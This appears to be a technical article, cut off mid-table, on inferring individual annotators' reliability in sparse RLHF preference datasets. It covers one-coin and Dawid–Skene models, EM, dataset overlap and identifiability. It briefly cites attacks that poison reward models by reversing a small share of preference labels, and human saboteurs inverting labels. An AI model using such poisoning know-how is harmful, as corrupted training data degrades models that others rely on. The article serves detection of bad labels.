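# Estimating the reliability of individual annotators when most items carry one or two labels

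## How can an annotator's reliability be inferred when nobody knows the right answers?

An annotator's reliability is the chance that a label from this person is correct. When the correct answers are known, researchers can measure it by comparing the annotator's labels with them. In many labelling projects nobody knows the answers, because producing them is the annotators' job. Reliability must then be inferred from agreement, since two people who have labelled the same items will match more often if both tend to be right. In the 1970s statisticians worked out how to estimate individual error rates from such matches, for use on medical records. The same methods apply to the human judgments that train language models, but most items there carry only one or two labels, so matches are scarce.

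Each item is a comparison, which consists of a prompt, such as a request to explain a tax rule, and two candidate responses. An annotator (or worker) picks the better response. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard use of these picks, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A second model, the reward model, learns to predict the annotators' picks, and the developer tunes the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a shorter method, direct preference optimization, in which the developer skips the reward model and tunes the language model on the picks themselves. With either method, a wrong label pushes the language model towards the worse response.

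Liu and colleagues cite rates of wrong labels above 20% in many preference datasets, and they attribute much of the problem to tired or underqualified people who drift into random answers when nobody checks their work. A contractor who had rated responses for several AI companies told Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, of sometimes choosing at random and sometimes picking the worst response to sabotage the training. One saboteur may matter even among hundreds of raters, though the contractor doubted it. *SAFER* (2025), a paper on safety in reward models, cites attacks that manipulated a model by reversing only 0.3% of the preference labels, which is about the share that one worker among 300 with equal workloads supplies. Those attackers calculated which labels to reverse, so a worker choosing by eye would probably do less damage per label.

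A developer therefore has reason to ask whether a particular worker is careless or malicious, since a tired worker may need shorter shifts, while everything a saboteur labeled is suspect. Liu and colleagues point out that training mixes all the annotators' labels together, so nobody can trace a flaw in the finished model back to one annotator. The developer has to look for evidence in the labels instead.

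### The one-coin model

Suppose W workers label N comparisons, each with one correct answer that nobody knows. The simplest way to describe the workers is the one-coin model. Worker i labels every comparison correctly with the same probability pᵢ and errs independently of the other workers, as if tossing their own biased coin for each comparison. This is a latent-truth model, which treats the correct label as unobserved and estimates it together with the workers' reliability.

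The algebra is easier if accuracy is rescaled. In *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, Bonald and Combes (2016) define a worker's reliability as θ = 2p − 1, where p is the probability that the worker is correct. A worker who is always right has θ = 1, one who guesses has θ = 0, and one who is always wrong has θ = −1. An accuracy of 0.84 becomes θ = 0.68.

Now take two workers, i and j, who have labelled the same comparison. With only two possible labels, they agree when both are right and also when both are wrong:

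P(agree) = pᵢpⱼ + (1 − pᵢ)(1 − pⱼ)

Putting (1 + θ)/2 in place of each p gives

P(agree) = [(1 + θᵢ)(1 + θⱼ) + (1 − θᵢ)(1 − θⱼ)] / 4 = (1 + θᵢθⱼ)/2

because the terms with a single θ cancel. The correct answer has dropped out. On the left stands something that anyone with the dataset can count, and on the right stand only the two reliabilities.

Two workers can agree less often than each is right. If each is right 84% of the time, both are right on 0.84 × 0.84, or 70.6%, of comparisons and both are wrong on 0.16 × 0.16, or 2.6%, so they agree on about 73%. A manager who concludes from 73% agreement that the workers get a quarter of their labels wrong has overestimated their error rate by more than half. The agreement rate also doesn't show how accurate each worker is, since a flawless worker paired with one of accuracy 0.73 would produce the same 73%. One agreement rate determines only the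 product θᵢθⱼ, where θ is 2 × accuracy − 1, and separating the two factors requires agreement rates with other workers.

### Random clickers, inverters and selective flippers

A random clicker picks labels without reading the items. Half of the picks are right by luck, so θ = 0, and the formula gives 50% agreement with every peer, however reliable the peer is. The crowdsourcing literature usually calls such people spammers.

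An inverter works out which response is better and then picks the other one. *Optimal Inference in Crowdsourced Classification via Belief Propagation* (Ok, Oh and colleagues, 2017) lists such deliberate adversaries among the hazards of real labelling platforms. An annotator who would have reached θ = 0.68 by answering honestly gets θ = −0.68 by inverting every answer. An inverter is more useful than a random clicker, because a developer who has identified the inverter can reverse the labels and recover all the information in them, whereas random clicks contain none.

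A selective flipper reverses only a share f of labels. Suppose the worker first forms an honest judgment, correct with probability (1 + θ)/2, and then reverses it with probability f. The label comes out correct if the judgment was right and stood, or was wrong and got reversed:

(1 − f)(1 + θ)/2 + f(1 − θ)/2 = [1 + θ(1 − 2f)]/2

If a worker reverses a random fraction f of their labels, their reliability falls from θ to θ(1 − 2f). At f = 1, the worker is an inverter, who reverses every label. At f = 1/2, reliability is zero, and the worker is indistinguishable in the one-coin model from someone who never reads the items.

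| Worker (honest accuracy 0.84 where skill matters) | θ | Share of labels correct | Agreement with an honest peer of accuracy 0.84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.68 | 84% | 73% |
| Selective flipper, f = 10% | 0.54 | 77% | 68% |
| Selective flipper, f = 25% | 0.34 | 67% | 62% |
| Random clicker | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Inverter | −0.68 | 16% | 27% |

By this reckoning, Cox's contractor labeled some items at random and inverted the labels on others. An equally skilled annotator who did each on half the items would have θ = −0.34.

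The inverter's values in the table are far from everyone else's, but the flipper's are not, and they get closer to an honest worker's as f shrinks. A worker who reverses 1% of labels agrees with the honest peer 72.7% of the time, compared with 73.1% for a worker who reverses none. Those few reversed labels could still all concern one subject that the worker cares about. Even with more data, θ alone cannot separate malice from middling skill, because the flipper with f = 10% has the same θ as an honest person who is right 77% of the time.

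### The Dawid–Skene model and EM

The one-coin model simplifies an older, richer model. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) wanted to estimate individual observers' error rates from patient records, which contain measurement errors, without knowing the patients' true responses.

A single accuracy figure for each annotator can hide a bias towards one label. Suppose an annotator favours whichever response appears first on the screen, so she is right 95% of the time when the first response is better and 73% of the time when the second is. If each case is equally common, her accuracy is 84%, and the one-coin model treats her the same as a colleague who is right 84% of the time in both cases. The Dawid–Skene model instead gives each annotator a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true answer and a column for each label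 the annotator might give. Her rows are (0.95, 0.05) and (0.27, 0.73). The one-coin model is the special case in which the two probabilities of a correct label are equal.

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) apply the model to preference comparisons and allow ties, so each matrix has three rows and three columns. An annotator who tends to avoid choosing a side has large entries in the column for ties. They average the three entries for correct answers to get one reliability score per person. Because each row must sum to one, the model has two free parameters per annotator with two labels and six with ties, compared with one in the one-coin model. In *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, an overview of the field, Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024) call the smaller number of parameters crucial when labels are few.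 Preference data usually has few labels.

Filling in a worker's matrix by counting requires the true answers, but working out the probable answers by giving better workers' votes more weight requires the matrices. Dawid and Skene had neither, so they used expectation–maximization (EM), which starts from a guess at one of them. A natural first guess takes the majority label on each item as provisionally true. EM then alternates between estimating the matrices from the answers and the answers from the matrices.

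In the expectation step, the analyst takes the current estimates of the workers' reliability as given and computes the probability of each possible true answer for each item. Suppose three workers compare two responses. The first, with an estimated accuracy of 0.84, picks response A, and the other two, each with an estimated accuracy of 0.6, pick B. If A is correct, the probability of these labels is 0.84 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.134. If B is correct, it is 0.16 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.058. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, A now has a probability of 0.70, even though two of the three workers chose B.

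In the maximization step, the analyst holds those probabilities fixed and uses them to give each worker fractional credit. The worker who picked A receives 0.70 of a correct answer for this comparison, and each of the other two receives 0.30. Adding up these fractions over all of a worker's items gives a new estimate of the worker's accuracy, or of the whole matrix. The analyst then repeats the expectation step with the new estimates, and alternates between the two steps until the estimates stop changing.

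Each round of EM either raises the likelihood, which is the probability the model gives to the observed labels, or leaves it unchanged. Dawid and Skene called the method "slow but sure", which is a fair description of how the likelihood rises. But EM may stop at a local maximum below the highest one, so the starting guess matters. According to Bonald and Combes, Dawid and Skene conceded that they did not know how accurate the resulting estimates were. EM also cannot make up for missing overlap between workers. When a comparison has a single label, the worker who gave it is scored against an answer for which that label is the only evidence.

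### What the model takes for granted

The agreement formula and most of the theory built on it hold only if all comparisons are equally hard, workers err independently, and each comparison has one correct answer.

Ok and colleagues explicitly assume that a worker's chance of error is the same on every task. When that is false, the formula can overestimate accuracy. Suppose half the comparisons are so easy that everyone gets them right and the other half are so hard that everyone guesses. Each worker is right 75% of the time, so θ = 0.5 and the formula predicts 62.5% agreement. The real rate is 75%, since workers always match on the easy half and match by chance on half of the rest. Applying the formula to that rate would give an estimated accuracy of 85%. Some models include a difficulty term for each item, but sparse labels can hardly support the extra parameters. Huang and colleagues argue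 that estimating truth and reliability together already protects people who happened to receive the ambiguous comparisons. This seems doubtful for a model without a difficulty term, because when the estimated answer is near 50–50, EM gives about half credit for either label, which pulls the worker's score towards one half.

Independence means that, given the true answer, one worker's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Shared tastes violate this assumption. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the tendency of longer answers to look more helpful as a common source of error, and two annotators who share this bias will make the same mistakes. Copying violates the assumption more severely. Cox reports that several of OpenAI's contractors lost their jobs for having AI do the work. If two workers paste their comparisons into the same chatbot and submit its choices, they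 agree every time, and the formula gives both perfect reliability even if the chatbot is right only 84% of the time.

The assumption that each item has one correct answer is weakest for preferences. The same textbook observes that one user may welcome a detailed answer that another finds too verbose. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to a second and actionable to a third. On some questions, people have no settled preference and give a label because the task requires one. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons involve a clear difference in quality, and for those the assumption is reasonable. The number of such comparisons varies by dataset. Liu and colleagues estimated how strongly people as a whole would favour one response over the other in four preference datasets. In three of them the preference was vague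 for most comparisons, and in the fourth, Skywork, it was mostly clear.

When people's preferences are divided, careful annotators can look like random clickers. Liu and colleagues model a careful annotator's label as a random draw from the opinions of the whole population. Under this model, if 60% of people prefer response A, two careful annotators agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, barely above the 0.5 expected from random clicking.

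Defenders of the latent-truth model respond by defining the truth in terms of annotators' answers. Huang and colleagues say that their "true preference" is a statistical summary of diverse annotations and need not be an objectively correct answer, though they also write that open-ended tasks rarely have a single correct response. Ok and colleagues suggest defining the truth as what most of the crowd would say if everyone answered. That keeps the mathematics valid but changes what θ measures. A worker with a low θ may be careless or hostile, or may be conscientious but have different tastes from the majority.

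## How much overlap do preference datasets contain?

An overlap is an occasion on which two workers have labelled the same comparison. If every comparison gets ℓ labels, the analyst can match each of a worker's labels against ℓ − 1 labels from other people. A worker with r labels therefore has

overlaps = r(ℓ − 1)

With 200 labels, that comes to 600 overlaps when ℓ = 4 and 200 when ℓ = 2. When ℓ = 1, there are no overlaps, no matter how many comparisons the developer buys.

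### Published datasets

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI's researchers trained a model to summarize Reddit posts. They usually collected one label per comparison, though 10–20% of each worker's questions came from a shared pool. Workers agreed with each other 72% of the time. Most comparisons for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, also had a single label, given by one of about 40 contractors. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that these contractors agreed about 73% of the time, which is the rate the one-coin model gives for two workers who are each right 84% of the time.

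Anthropic's data from the same year, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), has no overlap because workers wrote their own messages to a model and chose between two replies at each turn, so each person faced different comparisons. Roughly 20 workers supplied about 80% of the data. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, count 169,352 comparisons and 115 workers in the dataset. If the 80% figure holds for all of it, those 20 labelled an average of nearly 7,000 comparisons each, and the others about 360. PRISM, a 2024 dataset of conversations with 21 language models, also has one annotator per prompt, but its 1,500 workers labelled a median of 19 comparisons each.

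Anthropic judged its workers mainly by their writing, assuming that people who wrote well would also choose well. When its researchers later compared their own choices with the workers', the two groups agreed only about 63% of the time. If the researchers were right 84% of the time, then under the one-coin model the workers were right 69% of the time, although differences in taste would also lower the agreement.

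Some newer datasets have several labels for every comparison. MultiPref has four, two from people with a graduate degree in the subject and two from ordinary crowdworkers. The *ResponseRank* paper (2025) reports that MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons and 227 workers, so the average worker has about 184 labels and 550 overlaps. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used more than 6,400 workers. They asked three to five workers to label each comparison and kept the three labels that agreed best. The final dataset has 40,476 comparisons, so the average worker has about 19 labels and 38 overlaps.

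HelpSteer3's agreement figure is hard to compare with the others. Wang and colleagues report a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), but they calculated it after dropping outlying labels and removing comparisons on which even the three closest labels were far apart. Such filtering can make even random labels appear to agree. If five people choose randomly between two responses, at least three must match, so keeping the three closest labels always gives perfect agreement. HelpSteer3's workers used a six-point scale, which weakens this effect, and their real agreement may well be high. The filtering also removes labels that would be evidence against a careless or hostile worker.

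Community Alignment, the dataset that Zhang and colleagues built at Meta, concentrates its overlap on a small part of the data. At least ten people answered each of 2,582 prompts, choosing among four responses instead of two. Zhang and colleagues call it the first preference dataset in which annotators overlap on prompts, which overlooks HelpSteer3 and its 2024 predecessor. The shared prompts account for at least 25,820 of the 233,319 choices, or 11%. If Meta had spread them evenly, a worker with the median of 67 choices would have met about seven shared prompts and gained some 65 overlaps from them. (With four responses, workers who guess agree only a quarter of the time, so the two-label agreement formula needs adjusting.)

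The table collects these figures. Some workloads are simple averages, and a dash marks a figure that is unpublished or unclear.

| Dataset | Labels per comparison | Workers | Labels per worker | Overlaps per worker | Agreement | Can users tell workers apart? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries | Usually 1, plus a shared pool | – | – | From the pool | 72% between workers | – |
| InstructGPT | Mostly 1 | About 40 | – | Few | About 73% between workers | – |
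| Anthropic helpful–harmless | 1 | 115 | 1,470 on average, very uneven | 0 | About 63% with researchers | No |
| PRISM | 1 | 1,500 | 19 (median) | 0 | – | Yes |
| MultiPref | 4 | 227 | About 184 | About 550 | – | Apparently |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 3 kept out of 3–5 | Over 6,400 | About 19 | About 38 | Kappa 0.89 after filtering | – |
| Community Alignment | 10 or more on 2,582 prompts | 3,603 | 67 (median) | Uneven | – | Yes |

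The last column matters to outsiders because they can use overlap to assess a worker only if the release shows which labels came from the same person. The developer normally has that information.

Even where overlap exists, researchers often discard it. *ResponseRank* uses one of MultiPref's four labels for each training comparison, picked at random to imitate typical RLHF data. According to *Diverging Preferences* (2024), the standard practice is to reduce multiple labels to a majority vote before training, which hides who dissented. *PLURAL* (2026), a newer multi-country dataset, includes experiments on Community Alignment that use only the prompts workers wrote themselves, which left 53,988 rows for India and 32,648 for Brazil. That restriction makes sense for studying people's values, but it removes most or all of the overlap, because Meta created the overlap in Community Alignment by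 giving many people the same ready-made prompts.

### New comparisons or second labels?

OpenAI's researchers said they used single labels for InstructGPT because of cost, and for the summaries because they wanted as many labelled comparisons as possible. Anthropic's researchers hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would be as worthwhile as a smaller dataset with more checking. Other developers say less about their reasons, and Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, found that technical reports often explain such choices only partly or not at all.

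Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017) proved in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* that, with a fixed budget and an unlimited supply of unlabelled examples, labelling many examples once is better than labelling fewer examples repeatedly, provided the workers' quality exceeds a threshold. Intuitively, a model learns from many similar examples at once, so correct labels on some can outweigh a worker's mistake on another. The paper's experiments used images, some with simulated workers and some with real crowd labels. A developer who has bought only single labels may struggle to check whether workers meet the threshold, because agreement between workers is the usual evidence of their quality.

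Research on search engines found a similar result. *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) held the number of labels fixed and compared labeling one relevant passage for every query with labeling up to four for fewer queries. Ranking quality fell as the number of passages per query rose. This is only an analogy, because a second relevant passage adds new information about the query, while a second label on a comparison is another opinion about the same comparison.

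The summarization project directly measured the benefit of repeated labels. Taking the most common label from three workers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. This five-point rise understates the gain in accuracy because the researchers also made mistakes. If workers and researchers are equally reliable, 72% agreement implies an accuracy of about 83% in the one-coin model. For the combined label to agree with the researchers 77% of the time, it must be right about 91% of the time. Under these assumptions, the extra labels removed nearly half of the errors. But they also tripled the cost of each comparison, so the same budget would give the developer only a third as many comparisons to train on. By Khetan and colleagues' argument, that can be the worse use of the money.

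*Learning to summarize from human feedback* also contains evidence against using overlap to screen workers, since leaving out workers with poorer agreement did not improve the reward model. But the project had already tested its recruits and fired the lowest performers, so the remaining workers probably differed less from each other than an unscreened crowd would. The result is also weak evidence about a saboteur who reverses only a few labels.

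Repeated labels are normal outside preference data. In *Minority Reports*, Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025) describe repetition followed by a majority vote as the most common way to ensure label quality, but they found much of the repetition wasteful. On computer-vision data, they predicted which planned repeats would end up in the minority and cancelled them in advance, which removed over 35% of repeats while preserving more than 99.9% of the majority labels. This works well for someone who wants only the labels, but it makes workers harder to check because the cancelled repeats are those most likely to show a worker disagreeing with everyone else.

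The evidence against buying ever more comparisons is strong, but most of it concerns quality in general rather than second labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that adding 12 million unchecked preference pairs to an initial dataset barely improved a reward model, while adding checked and filtered pairs did help. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 290,000 of the checked and filtered pairs, beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) tested different budgets on five classification tasks, with good labels priced at $1 and weak ones at $0.10. Buying only weak labels worked best for budgets up to $64, and buying only good labels worked best above $1,024. These thresholds won't carry over to other tasks, but the pattern suggests that large projects have more reason to pay for quality, though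 second labels may not be the best way to get it.

Two studies address multiple labels more directly. Huang and colleagues estimated each annotator's reliability and gave more weight in training to comparisons on which reliable annotators agreed. A 5–0 vote therefore counts for more than a 3–2 vote, whereas ordinary training treats the two the same. They report better alignment than standard methods achieve, but their method starts from data with several labels per comparison, so the result shows how to use repeated labels but not whether they are worth buying. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Decisions about which annotators to trust can therefore change a dataset considerably, though the new verdicts are not necessarily correct.

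How to interpret disagreement also depends on the annotators' job. Coyne points out that agreement is a sensible check if they are supposed to apply the developer's standards or report facts, but the developer should expect them to differ if they represent the public. Meta collected overlapping labels for something like this second purpose, to measure how much preferences vary on a single prompt.

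None of these comparisons measures the value of being able to investigate a particular worker. The cost of overlap is easier to estimate. *Skywork-Reward-V2* puts the cost of a human-annotated pair at $0.10 to $0.70. At those rates, adding second labels to 5% of a dataset of 100,000 comparisons would cost $500 to $3,500, and adding them to the whole dataset would cost $10,000 to $70,000. Careful work can cost far more. Meta paid its annotators $28 to $90 an hour.

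### A team of 100 and a crowd of 5,000

Suppose a developer has one label for each of 100,000 comparisons and buys a second label for 5,000 of them, chosen at random, for a total of 105,000 labels. Each repeated comparison counts as one overlap for each of its two workers, so the workers have 10,000 overlaps in total. How useful these overlaps are depends on how many workers share them.

| | Team | Open crowd |
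|---|---|---|
| Workers | 100 | 5,000 |
| Labels per worker | 1,050 | 21 |
| Overlaps per worker | 100 | 2 |
| Pairs of workers | 4,950 | About 12.5 million |
| Shared comparisons per pair, on average | About 1 | About 0.0004 |

Some real projects resemble the team and others the crowd. Anthropic used a team of 115 workers, InstructGPT used 40, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* used fewer than 20. PRISM and HelpSteer3 are close to the crowd's 21 labels per worker. Real workloads are less even than in these two cases, so averages will overstate how much data there is on a worker who labeled few items.

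Each annotator on the team shares about 100 comparisons with others, but these are spread across 99 colleagues, an average of about one per pair. If second labels are assigned at random, more than a third of pairs share no comparisons. The developer can compare an annotator with the team as a whole but has almost no information about how often any two particular annotators agree.

In the crowd, only about one pair of workers in 2,500 has labeled the same item. A typical worker shares one item with each of two other workers, who have only about two overlaps themselves. By chance, roughly one worker in eight, or some 600 people, would have no overlap at all. Hiring more people at the same workload doesn't help, because the number of comparisons grows in proportion to the number of workers, so each worker still has two overlaps on average.

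The developer could get more overlaps for the same money by concentrating the repeat labels on fewer comparisons. The 5,000 extra labels would be enough to give about 556 comparisons ten labels each. Each label on those comparisons could then be checked against nine others, so a team member would have about 500 overlaps instead of 100, and a crowd worker 10 instead of 2. But those overlaps would come from fewer comparisons, about 56 instead of 100 for the team member and one instead of two for the crowd worker. If nine colleagues all disagree with a worker on one comparison, that is good evidence that the worker got it wrong, but it is evidence about only one of the worker's labels.

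## When can reliability not be determined, however much data there is?

More labels can make up for some gaps in overlap, but not all. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of the same kind would reveal it. A worker's reliability θ (twice the accuracy, minus one) is not identifiable if two different sets of reliabilities would produce the same data, because no method could then determine which set is true. Whether this happens depends mostly on which workers label the same items.

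### One label per comparison

Suppose every comparison has one label, and the first response is the better one in half of them. A developer can guarantee this balance by shuffling the order of the two responses. A worker with reliability θ then picks the first response with probability

½ × (1 + θ)/2 + ½ × (1 − θ)/2 = ½

whatever θ is. A flawless worker, a random clicker and an inverter all produce what looks like a series of fair coin tosses, and a billion more labels would look the same.

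EM still returns an estimate, but it is misleading because it reflects the starting point. If EM starts from an accuracy of 70%, it returns 70%. If it starts from majority votes, it gives every worker an accuracy of 100%, because the majority on each comparison is the worker's own label.

Unbalanced answers help only if the analyst knows how often each answer is correct. If the first response were better 70% of the time, an honest worker with θ = 0.68 would pick it on 64% of comparisons, a random clicker on 50% and an inverter on 36%. But a habit of favouring whatever appears first would also change these percentages. When the analyst can't rely on them, they need information from outside the labels, such as the output of a model that reads the items' text.

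### From two workers to three

With two labels per comparison, the agreement rate of two workers gives the product of their reliabilities, θ₁θ₂. Bonald and Combes show that a large crowd doesn't help to separate the two factors if everyone else clicks at random, because the probability of every possible pattern of labels still depends only on θ₁θ₂. If both workers are better than chance, the product does set a minimum for each reliability. For example, two workers who agree 73% of the time have θ₁θ₂ = 0.46. Since neither θ can exceed 1, neither can be below 0.46, so each worker is right at least 73% of the time.

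A third informative worker settles the matter. Write Cᵢⱼ for twice the agreement rate of workers i and j, minus one, which equals θᵢθⱼ in the one-coin model. For three workers i, j and k, the product CᵢₖCⱼₖ is θᵢθⱼθₖ², and dividing by Cᵢⱼ removes the first two factors:

θₖ² = CᵢₖCⱼₖ / Cᵢⱼ

Suppose Anna and Ben agree on 74% of the comparisons they share, Ben and Carla on 66%, and Anna and Carla on 62%. The three values of C are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24.

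| Worker | θ² | θ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.48 × 0.24 / 0.32 = 0.36 | 0.6 | 80% |
| Ben | 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64 | 0.8 | 90% |
| Carla | 0.24 × 0.32 / 0.48 = 0.16 | 0.4 | 70% |

Each comparison needed only two labels per item, so Anna and Ben could have shared one batch, Ben and Carla a second, and Anna and Carla a third. Bonald and Combes build an estimator on this identity. Its accuracy is a separate question from whether reliability can be determined at all.

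The identity fails if one of the three clicks at random. If Carla did, both of her values of C would be zero, and the formula for Anna would be zero divided by zero. The analyst would learn that Carla's θ is zero but could not determine Anna's and Ben's separately. Bonald and Combes therefore require at least three workers with nonzero θ.

Three agreement rates are just enough to solve for three unknowns, so they can only occasionally show that the model is wrong. If Carla agreed with Anna and with Ben 90% of the time, but Anna and Ben agreed with each other only 60% of the time, Carla's θ² would be 3.2, which is impossible. Adding a fourth worker, Dan, gives six agreement rates, which are enough for a real test. If the model is right, the Anna–Ben value of C times the Carla–Dan value should equal the Anna–Carla value times the Ben–Dan value. The data can still pass this test when all the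 workers share a bias.

### The mirror solution

The identity gives θ², so it does not determine the sign of θ. If Anna, Ben and Carla had reliabilities of −0.6, −0.8 and −0.4, they would agree as often as before but be right on only 20%, 10% and 30% of comparisons. When there are two possible labels and the answers are balanced, any set of reliabilities produces the same data as the set with every sign reversed. *Gradient Descent for Sparse Rank-One Matrix Completion for Crowd-Sourced Aggregation* (Ma, Olshevsky and colleagues, 2019) gives an extreme case: if all workers but one always agree, and the last always disagrees with them, we cannot tell from the labels which side is wrong.

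The analyst has to make an assumption to choose between the two solutions. Bonald and Combes assume that the reliabilities add up to more than zero, so that the crowd is right on average. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, assume that more than half of the annotators are better than chance. These assumptions usually pick the same solution, but they can differ when the reliabilities are, for example, 0.9, −0.3 and −0.3, because the sum is positive although most of the annotators are worse than chance. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, suggest assuming only that one designated annotator is better than chance. That seems safest for a developer, who can have a trusted employee label some of the same comparisons as the crowd.

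If the sum is positive, the analyst can find each worker's sign from quantities already known:

θₖ × (sum of all θ) = θₖ² + (sum of Cᵢₖ over the other workers)

Suppose Carla inverts her answers. Her agreement with Ben drops from 66% to 34% and with Anna from 62% to 38%, so her two values of C become −0.32 and −0.24. Her θ² is still 0.16, so the right-hand side is 0.16 − 0.32 − 0.24 = −0.40. Since we assume the sum of all θ is positive, her θ must be −0.4. If inverters outweighed honest workers, that sum would be negative, and the same calculation would wrongly classify the honest workers as inverters.

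With more than two possible answers, the data can reveal the sign as well. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026), which estimates the reliability of language models that answer the same questions, proves this for three or more informative raters, using how often three of them agree. Three people who are usually wrong about which of four responses is best will spread their choices over the three wrong ones and seldom all agree, whereas people who are always wrong about two responses will always agree. The result might apply to Community Alignment, where annotators chose among four responses, but it assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly, which would not hold if saboteurs all picked the worst response.

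### Who shares comparisons with whom

In sparse data, many workers don't belong to a triangle like Anna, Ben and Carla's. Ma and colleagues represent the crowd as a graph, with a point for each worker and a line between any two who have labelled the same comparison.

```
   Anna ---- Ben          Anna ---- Ben
      \      /              |        |
       \    /               |        |
       Carla               Dan ---- Carla
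```

In the square on the right, Anna shares comparisons with Ben and Dan but not with Carla. Suppose each of the four connected pairs agrees 74% of the time, so that the product of their θ values is 0.48. Anna and Carla could have θ = 0.6 while Ben and Dan have 0.8. Anna and Carla could also have θ = 0.48 while Ben and Dan make no errors (θ = 1). Multiplying θ for Anna and Carla by any factor, and dividing it for Ben and Dan by the same factor, leaves all four products unchanged, so the four agreement rates cannot determine the four unknown values of θ.

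This trade-off is possible whenever the workers fall into two groups and every line runs from one group to the other. Mathematicians call such a graph bipartite. An odd loop, meaning a closed path with an odd number of lines, rules it out. Going round the loop and alternately multiplying and dividing, the analyst arrives back at the first worker on the wrong step, so the factor that multiplied this worker's θ would also have to divide it. Only a factor of 1 does both. A triangle is the shortest odd loop, but a loop of five workers also works:

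θ₁² = C₁₂C₃₄C₅₁ / (C₂₃C₄₅)

Once the analyst knows one worker's θ, they can find each neighbour's θ by division, then those of the neighbours' neighbours, and so on through the connected part of the graph. Ma and colleagues prove that the reliabilities in a connected graph are identifiable, apart from the sign, if and only if the graph contains an odd loop. If the graph is in several pieces, each piece needs its own odd loop and its own assumption about the sign.

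Their statement of the theorem is too broad because it allows some workers to have θ = 0. A triangle with a random clicker at one corner is connected and has an odd loop, but by Bonald and Combes's argument, the other two workers' reliabilities still can't be determined. The safe procedure is to remove the random clickers first and then check the remaining graph. Ma and colleagues recommend something similar for their own algorithm, which ignores pairs whose C is close to zero.

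A study's design can easily produce a bipartite graph. Suppose a developer has every comparison labelled by one expert and one crowdworker, and they agree 72.5% of the time. The experts might be right 95% of the time and the crowdworkers 75%, or the crowdworkers 95% and the experts 75%, and no amount of data collected this way would show which. Anthropic's figure of 63% agreement between researchers and workers, taken alone, has the same weakness. If the graph is connected, having two experts label the same comparisons easily fixes this by creating an odd loop. MultiPref already has such pairs, because two experts and two crowdworkers label every comparison.

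Datasets with one label per comparison, such as PRISM, have no lines in their graphs. If just 5% of 100,000 comparisons were repeated, the graph for a team of 100 people would almost certainly be connected and contain many triangles. In an open crowd of 5,000, about 4,000 workers would belong to one large piece, which would very probably contain odd loops. Most of the other 1,000 would have no overlap with anyone, and the rest would be in small pieces, usually without an odd loop.

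The 4,000 annotators are not much better off in practice. Two connected annotators usually share only one comparison, so their observed agreement rate is either 0% or 100%. The theorem assumes that connected pairs share an unlimited number of comparisons, so it describes what the pattern of overlap would allow with far more data per pair.

### Workers who break the model

These results still hold for an inverter, because a worker with negative θ fits the one-coin model. A worker who reverses labels on only one subject, or who coordinates with a friend, does not fit the model, so the product formula fails for pairs that include that worker. Ma and Olshevsky (2020), in *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion*, call such workers corrupted and allow them to behave in any way.

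Each peer provides one estimate of a worker's θ, which is the C for the pair divided by the peer's own estimated θ. A corrupted peer can make this estimate arbitrarily bad. Ma and Olshevsky's method therefore discards up to F of the highest and F of the lowest estimates, where F is the largest number of corrupted peers that any worker might have. It averages the rest, does the same for every worker, and repeats until the values settle. (It first ignores signs and restores them at the end.)

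This requires more than an odd loop. Ma and Olshevsky prove that the method recovers the reliability of all the normal workers if and only if the graph is (2F + 1)-robust. This means that for any two separate groups of points, at least one group contains a point with 2F + 1 or more lines leading out of the group. (Each worker appears in this graph twice, once as a row and once as a column in the table of agreement rates.) Every worker therefore needs at least 2F + 1 peers, which is three to guard against one corrupted peer. With three peers, one estimate remains after the highest and lowest are discarded, but if there are only two and they disagree, there is no way to choose between them.

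The open crowd, with two peers per worker on average, does not meet even this minimum. The method does better on denser random graphs. The share of corrupted workers it can tolerate shrinks toward zero as the crowd grows, but so slowly that Ma and Olshevsky calculate it could still tolerate about 16% in a crowd of ten billion. The calculation uses a formula for very large graphs and requires the number of peers per worker to grow with the logarithm of the crowd's size. With 5,000 workers, each needs roughly eight or nine random peers just to connect the graph. Ma and Olshevsky mention an earlier method that works even when nearly half the workers are adversaries, but its guarantee requires most workers to label most of the items.

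### When pairs of labels are not enough

A single θ per worker is the easiest thing to determine. With two possible labels, the full Dawid–Skene model gives each worker two accuracies, one for each correct answer, and pairs of labels may then be insufficient even if every worker shares unlimited comparisons with every other. Here are two crowds in which all the workers are alike:

| | Crowd 1 | Crowd 2 |
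|---|---|---|
| Comparisons whose first response is better | 50% | 80% |
| Accuracy when the first response is better | 70% | 60% |
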